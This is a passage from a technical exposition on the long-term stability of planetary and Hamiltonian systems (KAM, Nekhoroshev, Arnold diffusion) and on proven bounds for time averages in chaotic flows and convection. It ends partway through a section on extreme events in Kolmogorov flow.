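A system with n degrees of freedom has n positions and n momenta. In exactly solvable cases, called integrable, we can replace these with n *actions* I, which stay constant, and n *angles* θ, which advance at constant rates. For the oscillator q' = p, p' = −q, the action is (q² + p²)/2 and the angle measures how far the point (q, p) has moved around its circle. For a planet that feels only the Sun's gravity, one of the actions is proportional to the square root of the semi-major axis, and its angle tracks the planet's position along the orbit.

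The energy of an integrable system depends only on the actions. A small perturbation of size ε adds a part that depends on the angles too:

H = H₀(I) + εH₁(I, θ)

The equations of motion are then

θ' = ω(I) + ε∂H₁/∂I, I' = −ε∂H₁/∂θ

where the frequencies ω are the derivatives of H₀. At ε = 0 every trajectory winds round a torus, the n-dimensional surface on which all the actions have fixed values. For ε > 0 the actions can change, but only at a rate of order ε, so a large change takes a time of at least order 1/ε. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so this elementary guarantee runs out after something like a thousand orbits.

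### Small divisors

Suppose the perturbation contains the term εh cos(k·θ), where k is a list of whole numbers. If the angles advance at the constant frequencies ω, this term makes the actions oscillate with amplitude

εh|k| / |k·ω|

The denominator can be very small. Laskar gives the mean motions that Laplace used, 109,182 arcseconds a year for Jupiter and 43,966.5 for Saturn. Five times Saturn's mean motion minus twice Jupiter's is 1,468.5 arcseconds a year, about 1/74 of Jupiter's. The term with this denominator has a period of roughly 900 years and shifts Saturn by up to 47 arcminutes along its orbit. Before Laplace found it in the 1780s, astronomers thought that Jupiter was steadily approaching the Sun and Saturn was receding.

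If k·ω is zero, the frequencies are resonant and the pushes add up. Even without an exact resonance, some whole-number combinations of two or more frequencies come arbitrarily close to zero, and each higher order in ε adds more of them. In 1841 Urbain Le Verrier found that third-order terms for the inner planets might be larger than second-order ones, and could not determine whether the planets were stable. Henri Poincaré later showed that such series generally diverge, although their first terms can stay accurate for a long time.

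### Which tori survive

Andrei Kolmogorov showed in 1954 that many tori survive anyway. Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser supplied detailed proofs and extensions, and the theory takes its name, KAM, from their initials. Giorgilli, Locatelli and Sansottera (2013), in *Kolmogorov and Nekhoroshev theory for the problem of three bodies*, state the theorem for smooth functions that have convergent power series. The matrix of second derivatives of H₀ must have a nonzero determinant, so that the frequencies change with the actions. The frequencies of the chosen torus must also stay away from every resonance:

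|k·ω| ≥ γ/|k|^τ for every nonzero k

with constants γ > 0 and τ ≥ n − 1. Then, for small enough ε, the perturbed system has an invariant torus with exactly these frequencies, within a distance of order ε from the original one.

The proof fixes the frequencies in advance and lets the torus move. Each correction leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the previous error, so the errors shrink fast enough to outweigh the effect of the small divisors.

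For each k, the condition excludes a strip of frequencies about 2γ/|k|^(τ+1) wide. If τ > n − 1, these widths have a finite sum proportional to γ, so a small γ excludes only a small fraction of frequencies. As ε goes to zero, the surviving tori fill almost all of the state space. But the resonances are dense, so the set of surviving tori contains no solid region, however small. Laskar points out that an arbitrarily small change in the starting state can replace a regular trajectory with a chaotic one. A measurement of finite accuracy therefore cannot establish that a planet is on a torus.

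### A curve that blocks drift

The standard map shows how a surviving torus can confine chaotic motion. It describes a rotor with angle θ and momentum p that receives a kick once per unit of time:

new p = p + K sin θ

new θ = θ + new p

At K = 0 the momentum never changes, and every line of constant p is an invariant curve. For small K, many of these lines survive as slightly bent curves that run all the way round in θ. The map sends the region below such a curve to itself, so no trajectory can cross from below the curve to above it. Adding 2π to p leaves the map unchanged, so each surviving curve has copies spaced 2π apart, and p can never drift past the next copy.

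As K grows, more trajectories between the curves become chaotic, and the curves break up. The last curves to break are those on which θ advances on average by the golden mean, about 0.618 of a turn, which is one of the hardest numbers to approximate with fractions. John Greene estimated in 1979 that they break at K ≈ 0.9716. Robert MacKay and Ian Percival gave a computer-assisted proof in 1985 that no such curve exists for K ≥ 63/64, or about 0.984. Once the last curve has broken, p can drift without limit, but just above the threshold the gaps in the broken curves are so narrow that trajectories take a very long time to pass through them.

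### Two degrees of freedom and more

Energy conservation keeps a trajectory on a surface of dimension 2n − 1, and a KAM torus has dimension n. With two degrees of freedom these dimensions are 3 and 2, so each torus divides the energy surface into an inside and an outside. A trajectory that starts between two tori stays between them forever. The tori therefore confine every trajectory, chaotic or regular, if ε is small enough and the ratio of the two frequencies varies from torus to torus at fixed energy.

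With three degrees of freedom, the energy surface has dimension 5 and the tori have dimension 3. Efthymiopoulos and Paez (2021), in *Arnold diffusion and Nekhoroshev theory*, compare the torus to a circle in ordinary space, which a path can go around even though the same circle would divide a plane. The gaps between the tori join into one connected web, and the tori no longer stop a trajectory from travelling along it to distant values of the actions.

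### Nekhoroshev's theorem

In the 1970s Nikolai Nekhoroshev proved that any such journey must be very slow. In the simplest version, H₀ is convex, meaning that its matrix of second derivatives has only positive eigenvalues. Then, for every small enough ε and every starting state,

|I(t) − I(0)| ≤ Cε^b whenever |t| ≤ T exp(cε^(−a))

with positive constants that do not depend on ε. For convex H₀, the exponents can be a = b = 1/(2n). Nekhoroshev's own condition, called steepness, is weaker and also covers many functions that are not convex.

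If n = 3 and, for illustration, c = T = 1, the guaranteed time is e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³, for ε = 10⁻¹², but only e^10, or about 22,000, for ε = 10⁻⁶. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the elementary estimate already gives about 100,000 for the same displacement, so the theorem improves on it only when the perturbation is extremely small.

The exponential comes from stopping a diverging series where its remainder is smallest. A change of coordinates can remove the angle-dependent terms of order ε, a second change those of order ε², and so on, but each step brings in new small divisors. After r steps, only the remainder can make the new actions drift. Giorgilli, Locatelli and Sansottera (2017), in *Secular dynamics of a planar model of the Sun-Jupiter-Saturn-Uranus system*, explain that near an equilibrium this remainder typically behaves like (r!)^s ε^r, where s ≥ 1 and ε is the distance from the equilibrium.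 For s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the remainder is smallest at about r = 10, where it equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, and then grows. For s = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is smallest at about r = 100, where it equals 9 × 10⁻⁴³.

Near a resonance, the coordinate changes cannot remove the resonant term, which pushes the actions along the direction k. If H₀ is convex, moving in that direction changes k·ω, so the system leaves the resonance and the pushes begin to cancel. Two small systems with the same perturbation, ε sin(θ₁ + θ₂), show why convexity matters.

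If H₀ = (I₁² + I₂²)/2, the sums J = I₁ + I₂ and φ = θ₁ + θ₂ obey the pendulum equations φ' = J and J' = −2ε cos φ, while I₁ − I₂ stays constant. On a trajectory that starts at the resonance J = 0, |J| never exceeds √(8ε), so each action stays within √(2ε) of its initial value.

If H₀ = (I₁² − I₂²)/2, then φ' = I₁ − I₂ and both actions change at the rate −ε cos φ. If I₁ = I₂ and φ = π initially, φ stays at π and both actions grow without bound at the constant rate ε. This H₀ satisfies Kolmogorov's condition on the second derivatives, but it is neither convex nor steep. The two-dimensional confinement argument does not apply either, because the frequency ratio is constant along the escape path.

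KAM theory guarantees stability forever for most starting states, while Nekhoroshev's theorem guarantees it for all of them, but only for a limited time. The second kind of result is easier to use on a real system because it covers every state compatible with a measurement. After proving a similar estimate for the Lagrange points, John Littlewood wrote that "while not eternity, this is a considerable slice of it", as Giorgilli and colleagues recall.

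### Arnold's mechanism

In 1964 Arnold gave an example in which trajectories really do drift. It couples a pendulum, with angle q and momentum p, to a rotor with angle φ and action J:

H = p²/2 + J²/2 + ε(cos q − 1)(1 + μ(sin φ + cos t))

At q = 0 the pendulum stands upright. The rotor's action obeys

J' = εμ(1 − cos q) cos φ

so J stays constant while the pendulum balances, and for each value of J these balanced states form an invariant torus. The balance is unstable. A slightly displaced pendulum swings right round, comes back almost upright, lingers there and swings again. During each swing J gets a small kick, whose sign depends on the rotor's angle at the time.

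With μ = 0, J never changes, so a trajectory that leaves one of these tori can only return to the same one. With μ ≠ 0, some trajectories leave one torus and approach another with a slightly different J. Arnold linked these connections into a *transition chain* and proved that a true trajectory follows the whole chain. J changes along the chain by an amount that does not shrink with μ, although the change takes longer as μ gets smaller. Boris Chirikov later named this behaviour Arnold diffusion.

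Efthymiopoulos and Paez simulated the model with ε = 0.03, μ = 0.01 and J near 0.42. Each swing took up to about 100 time units and changed J by about 0.001. If we treat the pendulum's swing as unperturbed, the largest possible kick is

2πμJ / sinh(πJ/(2√ε))

which gives 0.0011 for these values. If the kicks had random signs, J would need around a million swings to change by 1. Reducing ε a hundredfold, with μ and J unchanged, lowers the kick to about 10⁻¹⁸. The drift is thus real but exponentially slow in 1/√ε, as Nekhoroshev's theorem leads one to expect.

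Arnold's example is special because the factor 1 − cos q vanishes on the tori, so all of them survive. A general perturbation destroys the resonant ones and leaves gaps that the kicks may be too small to bridge. *Why are inner planets not inclined?* (Clarke, Fejoz and Guardia, 2022) describes how later proofs avoid this problem by following the larger surface that contains the tori, whether or not each torus survives. This works well when the unperturbed system already has an unstable balance like the pendulum's. When it has only stable tori, mathematicians have proved that diffusion is typical for three degrees of freedom if perturbations are only required to have finitely many derivatives. Arnold's original conjecture, which concerns functions with convergent power series, was still open in 2022.

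### Planets that drift

Arnold expected his mechanism to work in the three-body problem too. Clarke and colleagues proved that it works for a star with three planets, each much farther out than the one before, with the inner two orbits almost at right angles. For any finite list of shapes and orientations of the second planet's orbit, some trajectory comes close to each entry in turn. The planet can even reverse the direction of its orbit. The outermost planet carries most of the angular momentum, so a change that barely affects its own orbit can transform the second planet's.

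If ρ measures the planets' masses relative to the star's, the time this takes grows only like 1/ρ² as ρ decreases, far more slowly than an exponential. This is consistent with Nekhoroshev's theorem because the energy of planets that do not attract each other depends only on their semi-major axes, so the theorem can limit drift only in those axes. Conservation of angular momentum limits the eccentricities and inclinations when the orbits are nearly circular and close to one plane, as in the test based on the angular momentum deficit, but not when the inner orbits are at right angles.

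The semi-major axes can drift as well. In *A counterexample to the theorem of Laplace-Lagrange*, Clarke, Fejoz and Guardia (2023) place the third planet so far out that it takes longer to orbit once than the inner orbits take to precess. Laplace's stability result relies on averaging over the third planet's position. That averaging is no longer valid here, and the planet's semi-major axis can follow any finite sequence of values. In one version of the theorem, the drift time grows like ρ^(−35/3), a factor of 10³⁵ for ρ = 1/1000. The two inner orbits stay inclined to each other by more than 55°, so the theorem does not apply to the nearly flat Solar System.

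Capiński and Gidea (2025), in *Arnold Diffusion in the Full Three-Body Problem*, used interval arithmetic to reach realistic masses in a system of Neptune, its moon Triton and an asteroid, all moving in one plane. They proved that for every asteroid mass up to a million kilograms, the asteroid's energy changes by more than 10⁻¹¹ in their units along some trajectory. At the largest mass, this takes between 100 and 2,500 years, and for an asteroid a hundred times lighter it takes ten times as long. The change is tiny, but it does not shrink with the asteroid's mass. The drift is not exponentially slow, because the asteroid's motion near the Lagrange point L₁ is already chaotic when its mass is zero.

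Two other recent papers study the restricted three-body problem. *Semi-analytic construction of global transfers between quasi-periodic orbits in the spatial R3BP* (2025) uses transition chains to build routes between orbits in the Sun–Earth system. *Stochastic behavior along mean motion resonances in the restricted planar 3-body problem* (2026) applies probability estimates to motion along resonances between orbital periods.

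### How light the planets would have to be

Michel Hénon noticed early on that the proofs covered very little. According to Giorgilli and colleagues, under the estimates available at the time, Kolmogorov's theorem applied to the three-body problem only if the planets weighed less than a proton. Laskar reports that Laurent Niederman's 1996 application of Nekhoroshev's theorem to the Solar System required planets of about 10⁻¹³ solar masses. An asteroid 50 km across has roughly that mass, and Jupiter is ten billion times heavier.

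These thresholds come from crude estimates and may be far from the point where planets become unstable. A computer can improve them by carrying out the first r coordinate changes explicitly, leaving a perturbation of order ε^r instead of ε. In a 2013 study, Giorgilli and colleagues then found a lower bound on the time the actions would take to move from within a distance R₀ of a torus to a larger distance R. They divided R − R₀ by the greatest possible drift speed, which after r further steps is proportional to R^(r+2), and chose the R and r that gave the longest time.

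A calculation for the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn gave stability times comparable with the age of the universe, but only after many terms of the series were discarded. The infinite remainder was estimated as twice its first term, so the result is not presented as a rigorous proof.

The 2017 study added Uranus, with all the orbits in one plane and the equations averaged over the planets' positions. An earlier attempt had expanded the equations around circular orbits and failed, because the real eccentricities are about twice what that method could handle. Expanding around a torus close to the real motion worked better. Every state within a certain distance of this torus stays near it for the age of the universe, but that distance is about ten times too small to cover the uncertainty in the observations. Giorgilli and colleagues say this result, too, lacks a rigorous computer-assisted proof, though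 they think one is possible. They also cite a simple estimate that resonances would need about 10¹⁸ years to eject Uranus.

### Mercury and the inner planets

The inner planets move much more chaotically. In Laskar's calculations, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to 150 metres in 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years, so a single computed trajectory beyond that time shows only one possible future.

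Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau therefore ran 2,501 simulations over 5 billion years, all compatible with what astronomers know about the planets today. In about 1% of them Mercury's eccentricity rose sharply, in many cases far enough for a collision with Venus or the Sun. In one, Mars's eccentricity rose as well, and the disruption that followed made it possible for the Earth to collide with Mars or Venus.

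These odds depend on general relativity, which adds a small term to the equations. When Laskar left it out, Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.9 in more than half of 1,000 simulations with averaged equations. Mercury's orbit turns in its plane at 5.58 arcseconds a year with relativity and 5.15 without it. Jupiter's orbit turns at 4.25 arcseconds a year, and Mercury's eccentricity can grow very large if the two rates match.

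Mercury's orbit is surprisingly stable when relativity is included. Nearby trajectories of the inner planets separate by a factor of e about every 5 million years, but recent estimates give the orbit an even chance of remaining stable for 30 to 40 billion years. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) rejects Nekhoroshev's theorem as the explanation. In more than 1,000 simulated solutions, the Lyapunov exponents did not extend down to zero, so KAM tori near the real orbits are rare, if they exist at all, and the slow drift is not Arnold diffusion through narrow gaps between tori.

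Their own explanation involves *quasi-integrals*, quantities that the strongest resonances leave unchanged. A term in k·θ pushes the actions I along k, so if every strong term has a k perpendicular to a fixed vector v, none can change v·I. Mogavero and colleagues found three symmetries of this general kind among the strongest resonances, and only weak resonances break them. They also computed all the Lyapunov exponents of a model in which the outer planets follow prescribed orbits. The corresponding timescales ranged from a few million years to about 500 million, and the quasi-integrals were among the slowest-changing quantities.

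This is strong numerical evidence that quasi-integrals restrict the chaotic drift of the inner planets, but it does not establish a limit that holds for every trajectory.

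## Rigorous bounds on long-time averages

The useful quantity in a chaotic flow is often an average, such as the average heat it carries or power it uses. Long-run averages can have proven bounds that hold for every trajectory, and the proofs all start from one fact about derivatives.

### The average of a derivative

Let x' = f(x), and let V be any differentiable function of the state. Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate f·∇V, and the average of that rate from time 0 to time T is

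(V(x(T)) − V(x(0))) / T

If the trajectory stays in a bounded region B, the numerator stays bounded while T grows, so the average tends to zero. Adding f·∇V to a quantity Φ therefore leaves its long-run average unchanged, and an average cannot exceed a maximum:

average of Φ ≤ maximum over B of (Φ + f·∇V)

This holds for every V, and we can evaluate the right-hand side without computing a trajectory. V is called an *auxiliary function*. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it need not decrease along trajectories. Replacing the maximum with the minimum gives a lower bound.

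Goluskin proves in one line that the mean of xy in the Lorenz system is never negative, even though xy is negative on parts of the attractor. If V = −x²/(2σ), then V' = −x(y − x) = x² − xy, so xy + V' = x². The mean of xy therefore equals the mean of x².

Other choices of V give more such identities. V = z shows that the mean of xy is β times the mean of z, and V = (y² + z²)/2 shows that r times the mean of xy equals the mean of y² + βz². Combining all three gives

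β(r − 1)(r − 1 − mean of z) = mean of [(x − y)² + β(z − r + 1)²]

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so for r > 1 the mean of z is at most r − 1. This proves Malkus's bound of 27 for Lorenz's constants. A trajectory can reach the bound only by spending almost all its time near the line x = y, z = 27, which passes through the two outer equilibria. A typical chaotic trajectory has a mean z of about 23.5.

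### The best V gives the exact maximum

Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering proved in *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* that this method can get as close to the true maximum as we like. Suppose that B is a trapping region, that f is continuously differentiable and that Φ is continuous. Then

largest average of Φ on any trajectory = infimum over V of [maximum over B of (Φ + f·∇V)]

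The infimum is the greatest lower limit of the bounds. Sometimes no single V attains it, but some V always comes arbitrarily close.

The proof replaces trajectories with probability distributions on B. In the long run, the fraction of time a trajectory spends in each part of B defines a distribution μ that the flow leaves unchanged, called an *invariant measure*. The largest time average of Φ equals its largest average over any invariant measure. No trajectory can exceed this value, because each trajectory's time average equals the average of Φ over some invariant measure. Some trajectories attain it, because we can choose a maximising measure that does not split into separate invariant parts and then apply Birkhoff's ergodic theorem.

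*Optimal time averages in non-autonomous nonlinear dynamical systems* (Doering and McMillan, 2020) gives the rest of the argument in a few lines. A measure μ is invariant exactly when the integral of f·∇V against μ is zero for every V. If the integral is nonzero for some V, multiplying that V by a large constant of the right sign makes the integral of Φ + f·∇V as negative as we like. So we can maximise over all probability measures, invariant or not, if for each one we minimise this integral over V. A standard minimax theorem lets us swap the order and choose V before μ. Once V is fixed, the maximising μ puts all its weight on the point where Φ + f·∇V is largest, which gives the right-hand side of the theorem.

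When f and Φ are polynomials, it is enough to search over polynomial V. *Finding extremal periodic orbits with polynomial optimization* (Lakshmi, Fantuzzi and colleagues, 2020) proved that sum-of-squares bounds converge to the true maximum as the degree of V rises, if B is defined by polynomial inequalities that satisfy a mild technical condition. But the theorem gives no upper bound on the degree needed for a given accuracy, and the computation may be too large to run.

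### Extreme averages on unstable orbits

The mean of z⁴ in the Lorenz system shows how quickly the bounds can converge. *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* gives these values:

| Degree of V | Upper bound on the mean of z⁴ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 635,908 |
| 6 | 595,152 |
| 8 | 592,935 |
| 10 | 592,827.568 |
| 12 | 592,827.344 |
| Value on the shortest periodic orbit | 592,827.338 |

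The shortest periodic orbit loops once around each outer equilibrium. The degree-four upper bound on the mean of z⁴ is 7% above this orbit's value, and the degree-twelve bound is above it by about one part in 100 million. The orbit therefore almost certainly has the largest mean of z⁴, although the computation is numerical and nobody has proved this. The outer equilibria maximise the mean of z, but their mean of z⁴ is smaller, at 27⁴ = 531,441.

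A good V also shows where the extreme trajectories are. Let U be the bound and let g = U − Φ − f·∇V, which is never negative. If a trajectory's average of Φ is within ε of U, then g averages at most ε along it, so g exceeds a level M for at most a fraction ε/M of the time. For the degree-ten polynomial, the shortest orbit has ε ≈ 0.23. Any trajectory whose average is at least as close to U must spend at least 99.97% of its time where g ≤ 1,000.

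Lakshmi and colleagues searched for periodic orbits of a nine-variable shear-flow model, starting from points where g is low, and found three new families. One family has the lowest mean energy dissipation and the highest mean disturbance energy for Reynolds numbers between about 81 and 125. (The Reynolds number is speed times size divided by viscosity.) *Locating Extremal Periodic Orbits for the Planar Circular Restricted Three Body Problem* (2025) applies the same idea to orbits around two massive bodies.

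The equilibria and periodic orbits of the Lorenz system are all unstable, but the bounds still have to hold for them. This can make a bound much weaker, as the system x' = x − x³ shows. Every trajectory that starts away from 0 converges to 1 or −1, so its long-time mean of x² is 1. The trajectory that starts at 0 stays there and has mean 0, so no choice of V can give a lower bound above 0.

Goluskin bounded eighteen averages in the Lorenz system, and all eighteen have their minimum at the unstable origin. Seven have their maximum at the outer equilibria, and ten seem to have theirs on the shortest periodic orbit. A sharp bound can therefore be far from any average seen in an experiment, and a better V cannot bring it closer.

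### The background method for fluids

Charles Doering and Peter Constantin developed a version of this argument for fluids in the 1990s, before computers could search for V. Their *background method* splits the flow into a profile the mathematician chooses and a remainder that is almost entirely unknown.

Consider fluid between two parallel plates a distance h apart, one at rest and the other moving at speed U. The power that viscosity turns into heat, per unit mass, is ε = ν⟨|∇u|²⟩, where angle brackets denote an average over space and time. Choose a profile φ(z) for the velocity along the plates that rises from 0 at one plate to U at the other, and let v = u − φ be the remainder, which vanishes at both plates. Since the average rate of change of |v|² is zero, the Navier–Stokes equations give

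ε = ν⟨φ'²⟩ − ⟨ν|∇v|² + 2φ'v₁v₃⟩

Here v₁ is the component of v along the motion and v₃ is the component across the gap. If the second average is nonnegative for every incompressible v that vanishes at the plates, then ε ≤ ν⟨φ'²⟩, a bound that depends only on the chosen profile. This requirement on the second average is called the *spectral constraint* because it amounts to a condition on the eigenvalues of a linear problem.

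A straight-line profile gives the dissipation of smooth, layered flow, νU²/h², but it satisfies the constraint only at low speeds. At high speeds, we can put all the shear into two layers of thickness δ next to the plates, with φ' = U/(2δ) inside them and zero between them. Because v vanishes at the plates, it cannot become large within such thin layers, and |⟨2φ'v₁v₃⟩| is at most (Uδ/4)⟨|∇v|²⟩. Setting δ = 4ν/U satisfies the constraint, and then

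ε ≤ U³/(8h)

The bound does not depend on viscosity. For water between plates 1 cm apart, with one moving at 1 m/s, it limits dissipation to 12.5 watts per kilogram, while smooth flow would dissipate 0.01. Doering and Constantin's original constant was 0.088 rather than 1/8, and Plasting and Kerswell lowered it to about 0.0086 in 2003 by optimising the profile. In simulations of turbulence at moderate speeds, the corresponding value is about a tenth of Plasting and Kerswell's constant and falls slowly as the speed rises.

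The calculation is an auxiliary-function proof with Φ = ν|∇u|² and V equal to the average of |u − φ|² over the fluid. V measures the squared distance of u from a chosen centre φ, as in the proofs for the Lorenz ball and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The argument requires only an energy inequality, so it also applies to weak solutions, which may not be smooth.

*The background method* (Fantuzzi, Arslan and Wynn, 2021) treats the general case, in which V also has an adjustable weight. With the right choice of variables, finding the best profile and weight is a convex problem. Even a rough profile gives a valid bound. The paper lists eleven classes of flow for which researchers have found bounds, including channel flow, flow between rotating cylinders and convection in porous rock.

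### How much heat convection can carry

In *Rayleigh–Bénard convection*, a fluid layer is warm below and cold above. The *Rayleigh number* Ra measures how strongly buoyancy drives the fluid compared with the viscosity and heat conduction that resist it. It grows with the temperature difference and the cube of the depth. The *Nusselt number* Nu is the average heat transport divided by what conduction alone would carry. The *Prandtl number* is the ratio of viscosity to thermal diffusivity.

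In Lorenz's three-variable model of this layer, Nu equals 1 + 2/r times the mean of z. Malkus's bound therefore limits Nu to 3 − 2/r, or 2.93 at r = 28, compared with about 2.68 on a typical chaotic trajectory. Nu stays below 3 in the model however strong the heating, but in a real layer it keeps growing. A useful bound therefore has to come from the full equations.

For those, we choose a background temperature τ(z) that falls from 1 at the bottom to 0 at the top, and write θ = T − τ. Ding and Kerswell (2019), in *Exhausting the background approach for bounding the heat transport in Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, give the result as

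Nu ≤ (⟨τ'²⟩ − a)/(1 − a)

provided that, for every θ that vanishes at the plates and every incompressible velocity u that satisfies the boundary conditions,

⟨(a/Ra)|∇u|² + |∇θ|² + 2θwτ'⟩ ≥ 0

Here w is the vertical velocity, and a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the kinetic energy in V. The two-layer profile works again, and the estimate used for shear flow allows δ = 4√(a/Ra). Choosing a = 1/3 then gives Nu < 0.325 Ra^(1/2) for Ra above about 21. Constantin's *Bounds for Turbulent Transport* gives a similarly short proof that Nu ≤ 4Ra^(1/2) + 1.

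Malkus, Howard and Busse developed an older approach, which maximises heat transport over all flows that satisfy a few averaged balances. Busse's approximate calculation in 1969 gave (Ra/1035)^(1/2), or 0.031 Ra^(1/2). *Optimal Heat Transport in Rayleigh-Bénard Convection* (2015) credits Kerswell with showing that the two approaches reach the same optimum, one from below and the other from above.

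The best results at large Ra depend on the plates and the fluid:

| Conditions | Upper bound on Nu |
|---|---|
| Fluid sticks to the plates, any Prandtl number | 0.02634 Ra^(1/2) |
| Fluid slides freely along the plates, two dimensions, any Prandtl number | 0.106 Ra^(5/12) |
| Fluid sticks to the plates, infinite Prandtl number | constant × Ra^(1/3) |

Plasting and Kerswell also obtained the first constant, by optimising the profile numerically. Olson, Goluskin and colleagues (2020) report the second bound in *Heat transport bounds for a truncated model of Rayleigh–Bénard convection* and note that no known solution in that setting has Nu growing faster than Ra^(1/3).

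Experiments and simulations give exponents between 0.28 and 0.38, according to *A lower bound on the Nusselt number in stochastically forced Rayleigh–Bénard convection* (Földes and Park, 2026). *Heat transport in a hierarchy of reduced-order convection models* (Olson and Doering, 2022) cites results in which the exponent stays near 1/3 from about Ra = 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. Over that range, Ra^(1/3) grows 46-fold and Ra^(1/2) grows 316-fold. The difference matters most for oceans and atmospheres, where Ra can exceed 10²⁰, while experiments and simulations stop at about 10¹⁷. Extrapolating from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ multiplies the heat transport by 10 if the exponent is 1/3 and by 32 if it is 1/2.

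*The role of boundary conditions in scaling laws for turbulent heat transport* (2021) retells Malkus's physical argument for the exponent 1/3, which also uses thin layers. Almost the whole temperature drop occurs in layers of thickness δ at the plates, so Nu is proportional to 1/δ. If each layer is on the verge of convecting by itself, its own Rayleigh number, proportional to Ra·δ³, has a fixed critical value. Then δ is proportional to Ra^(−1/3), and Nu to Ra^(1/3). The background proof needs much thinner layers, proportional to Ra^(−1/2), because its constraint must hold for combinations of u and θ that no real flow produces. At infinite Prandtl number, the temperature determines the velocity at every instant, which excludes most of those combinations and lowers the bound to Ra^(1/3).

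*Upper bounds on Nusselt number at finite Prandtl number* (2014) connects the two regimes with bounds for large but finite Prandtl numbers. Up to constants, Nu is at most (Ra ln Ra)^(1/3) when Pr exceeds this value, and at most (Ra ln Ra/Pr)^(1/2) when Pr is smaller.

No one knows whether heat transport can grow as fast as Ra^(1/2) in a buoyancy-driven flow between plates to which the fluid sticks. Ding, Wen and Li (2026), in *Optimal heat transport at the edge of energy stability*, point out that known exact steady flows reach only Ra^(1/3), whereas specially designed flows reach Ra^(1/2) but would need an artificial force to sustain them. They looked for mean temperature profiles that only just satisfy a stability condition much like the spectral constraint, and also required each profile to satisfy the averaged heat equation, which a background profile need not do. The resulting heat transport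 is 0.0245 Ra^(1/2), or 93% of the upper bound. This suggests that adding the averaged heat equation as a constraint would barely lower the bound, but the result is neither a new bound nor a flow that solves the full equations.

### Where quadratic V stops

Ding and Kerswell tried to lower the Ra^(1/2) bound by making the background more general. In two dimensions with freely sliding fluid, they let the background temperature vary horizontally and added a background velocity. The optimum still had a temperature profile that depends only on height and no background velocity, giving a bound of 0.055 Ra^(1/2). They could not rule out a family of better solutions unconnected to the one they followed. The lower exponent of 5/12 for the same setting comes from using an additional balance for vorticity, which is available because the fluid slides freely. Adding a background velocity did not improve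 that bound either.

*Limitations of the background field method applied to Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Nobili and Otto, 2016) showed that, at infinite Prandtl number, the background method cannot give a bound better than a constant times Ra^(1/3)(ln Ra)^(1/15), according to *Infinite Prandtl number convection with Navier-slip boundary conditions* (Seis, 2025). *Sharp bounds on the Nusselt number in Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Chanillo and Malchiodi, 2020; published in a journal in 2025) removed the logarithm by analysing how temperature determines velocity. This shows that the limit comes from the method rather than the fluid, but the improvement matters more for theory than for prediction, because the logarithmic factor is only about 1.27 at Ra = 10¹⁵.

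Fantuzzi and colleagues note that the duality theorem extends to well-posed partial differential equations, so a better V must exist for these equations wherever the background method is not sharp. Smaller models show how such a V might improve the bounds. Olson and colleagues reduced the convection equations to eight variables and computed polynomial V of degree up to eight. The bounds were sharp or nearly sharp for many parameter values, whereas quadratic V gave sharp bounds only at small Ra. In this model, steady flows carry the most heat at small Ra, but periodic flows carry more at some larger values.

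*Extreme flows* (2026) proposes similar polynomial searches for full fluid equations, after reducing them to finitely many modes. A bound for the reduced model may not hold for the fluid, because the discarded modes might also carry heat. Researchers still try quadratic V first in new settings. *Rapidly rotating internally heated convection* (2026) uses a quadratic V to prove a lower bound on the mean temperature of a rotating, internally heated fluid.

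### A lower bound that needs noise

Upper bounds on Nu do not guarantee that a heated layer convects. A layer at rest is a solution with Nu = 1 at every Rayleigh number, even when it is unstable, so no lower bound above 1 can hold for all solutions. The same difficulty arises for x' = x − x³, but in a fluid, adding noise can remove it, because a state of rest does not persist under constant random disturbance.

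Földes and Park added random temperature fluctuations of strength s, with s at most 1, to two-dimensional convection at infinite Prandtl number with freely sliding fluid. They proved that the expected long-run Nusselt number satisfies

Nu − 1 ≥ c(s³Ra)^(7/192)

once s³Ra is large enough, where c depends only on the width of the layer. The usual inequality for V fails near the state of rest, so they require it to hold only after averaging over a short time. The noise pushes the fluid away from rest and an unstable pattern then grows, so with a definite minimum probability the fluid soon leaves the states that carry little heat.

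The bound grows so slowly that Ra must increase 180-million-fold to double the guaranteed excess over conduction, though Földes and Park did not try to optimise the exponent. The bound holds for every starting temperature of finite energy and for arbitrarily weak noise, if Ra is high enough. To their knowledge, this is the first lower bound growing with Ra that anyone has proved for the standard convection equations without relying on unproven assumptions about the flow.

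## Extreme events that a confinement bound does not exclude

A quantity can stay low for a long time and then briefly jump to several times its usual value, even when the system is inside an absorbing set and the quantity's long-run average is bounded. These two limits do not determine how high such a burst goes, how often bursts occur or when the next one will start. A burst in one variable may also hardly show in another. Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Extreme Events*, therefore define extreme events by choosing a quantity and a threshold and counting a state as extreme if the quantity is above the threshold there.

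### Bursts in a confined flow

A common test case is Kolmogorov flow, in which a two-dimensional fluid moves in a periodic square of side 2π. A steady force sin(4y) pushes the fluid along the x-axis in bands of alternating direction. The viscosity is 1/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number, and most studies take Re = 40. The force supplies power I and viscosity dissipates power D, both averaged over the square, so the average energy changes at the rate I − D.

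One steady solution, with velocity 2.5 sin(4y), has dissipation D = 1.25, but it is unstable, and the chaotic flow dissipates far less. *Dynamical indicators for the prediction of bursting phenomena in high-dimensional systems* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2016) reports simulations in which D mostly stays near 0.1, with short bursts at irregular intervals. *A variational approach to probing extreme events in turbulent dynamical systems* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2017) reports a mean D of 0.117 and classes dissipation as extreme above 0.194, two standard deviations above the mean.

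The earlier bounds for two-dimensional fluids apply to this flow, but they are far above these values. The inequality for the gradient norm becomes

D' ≤ 0.5 − D/40

so D eventually stays near or below 20. The long-run mean has a tighter limit. If A is the strength of the sin(4y) part of the flow, then I = A/2, and that part alone dissipates A²/5. The energy stays bounded, so I and D have the same long-run mean, and

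½(mean of A) = mean of D ≥ mean of A²/5 ≥ (mean of A)²/5

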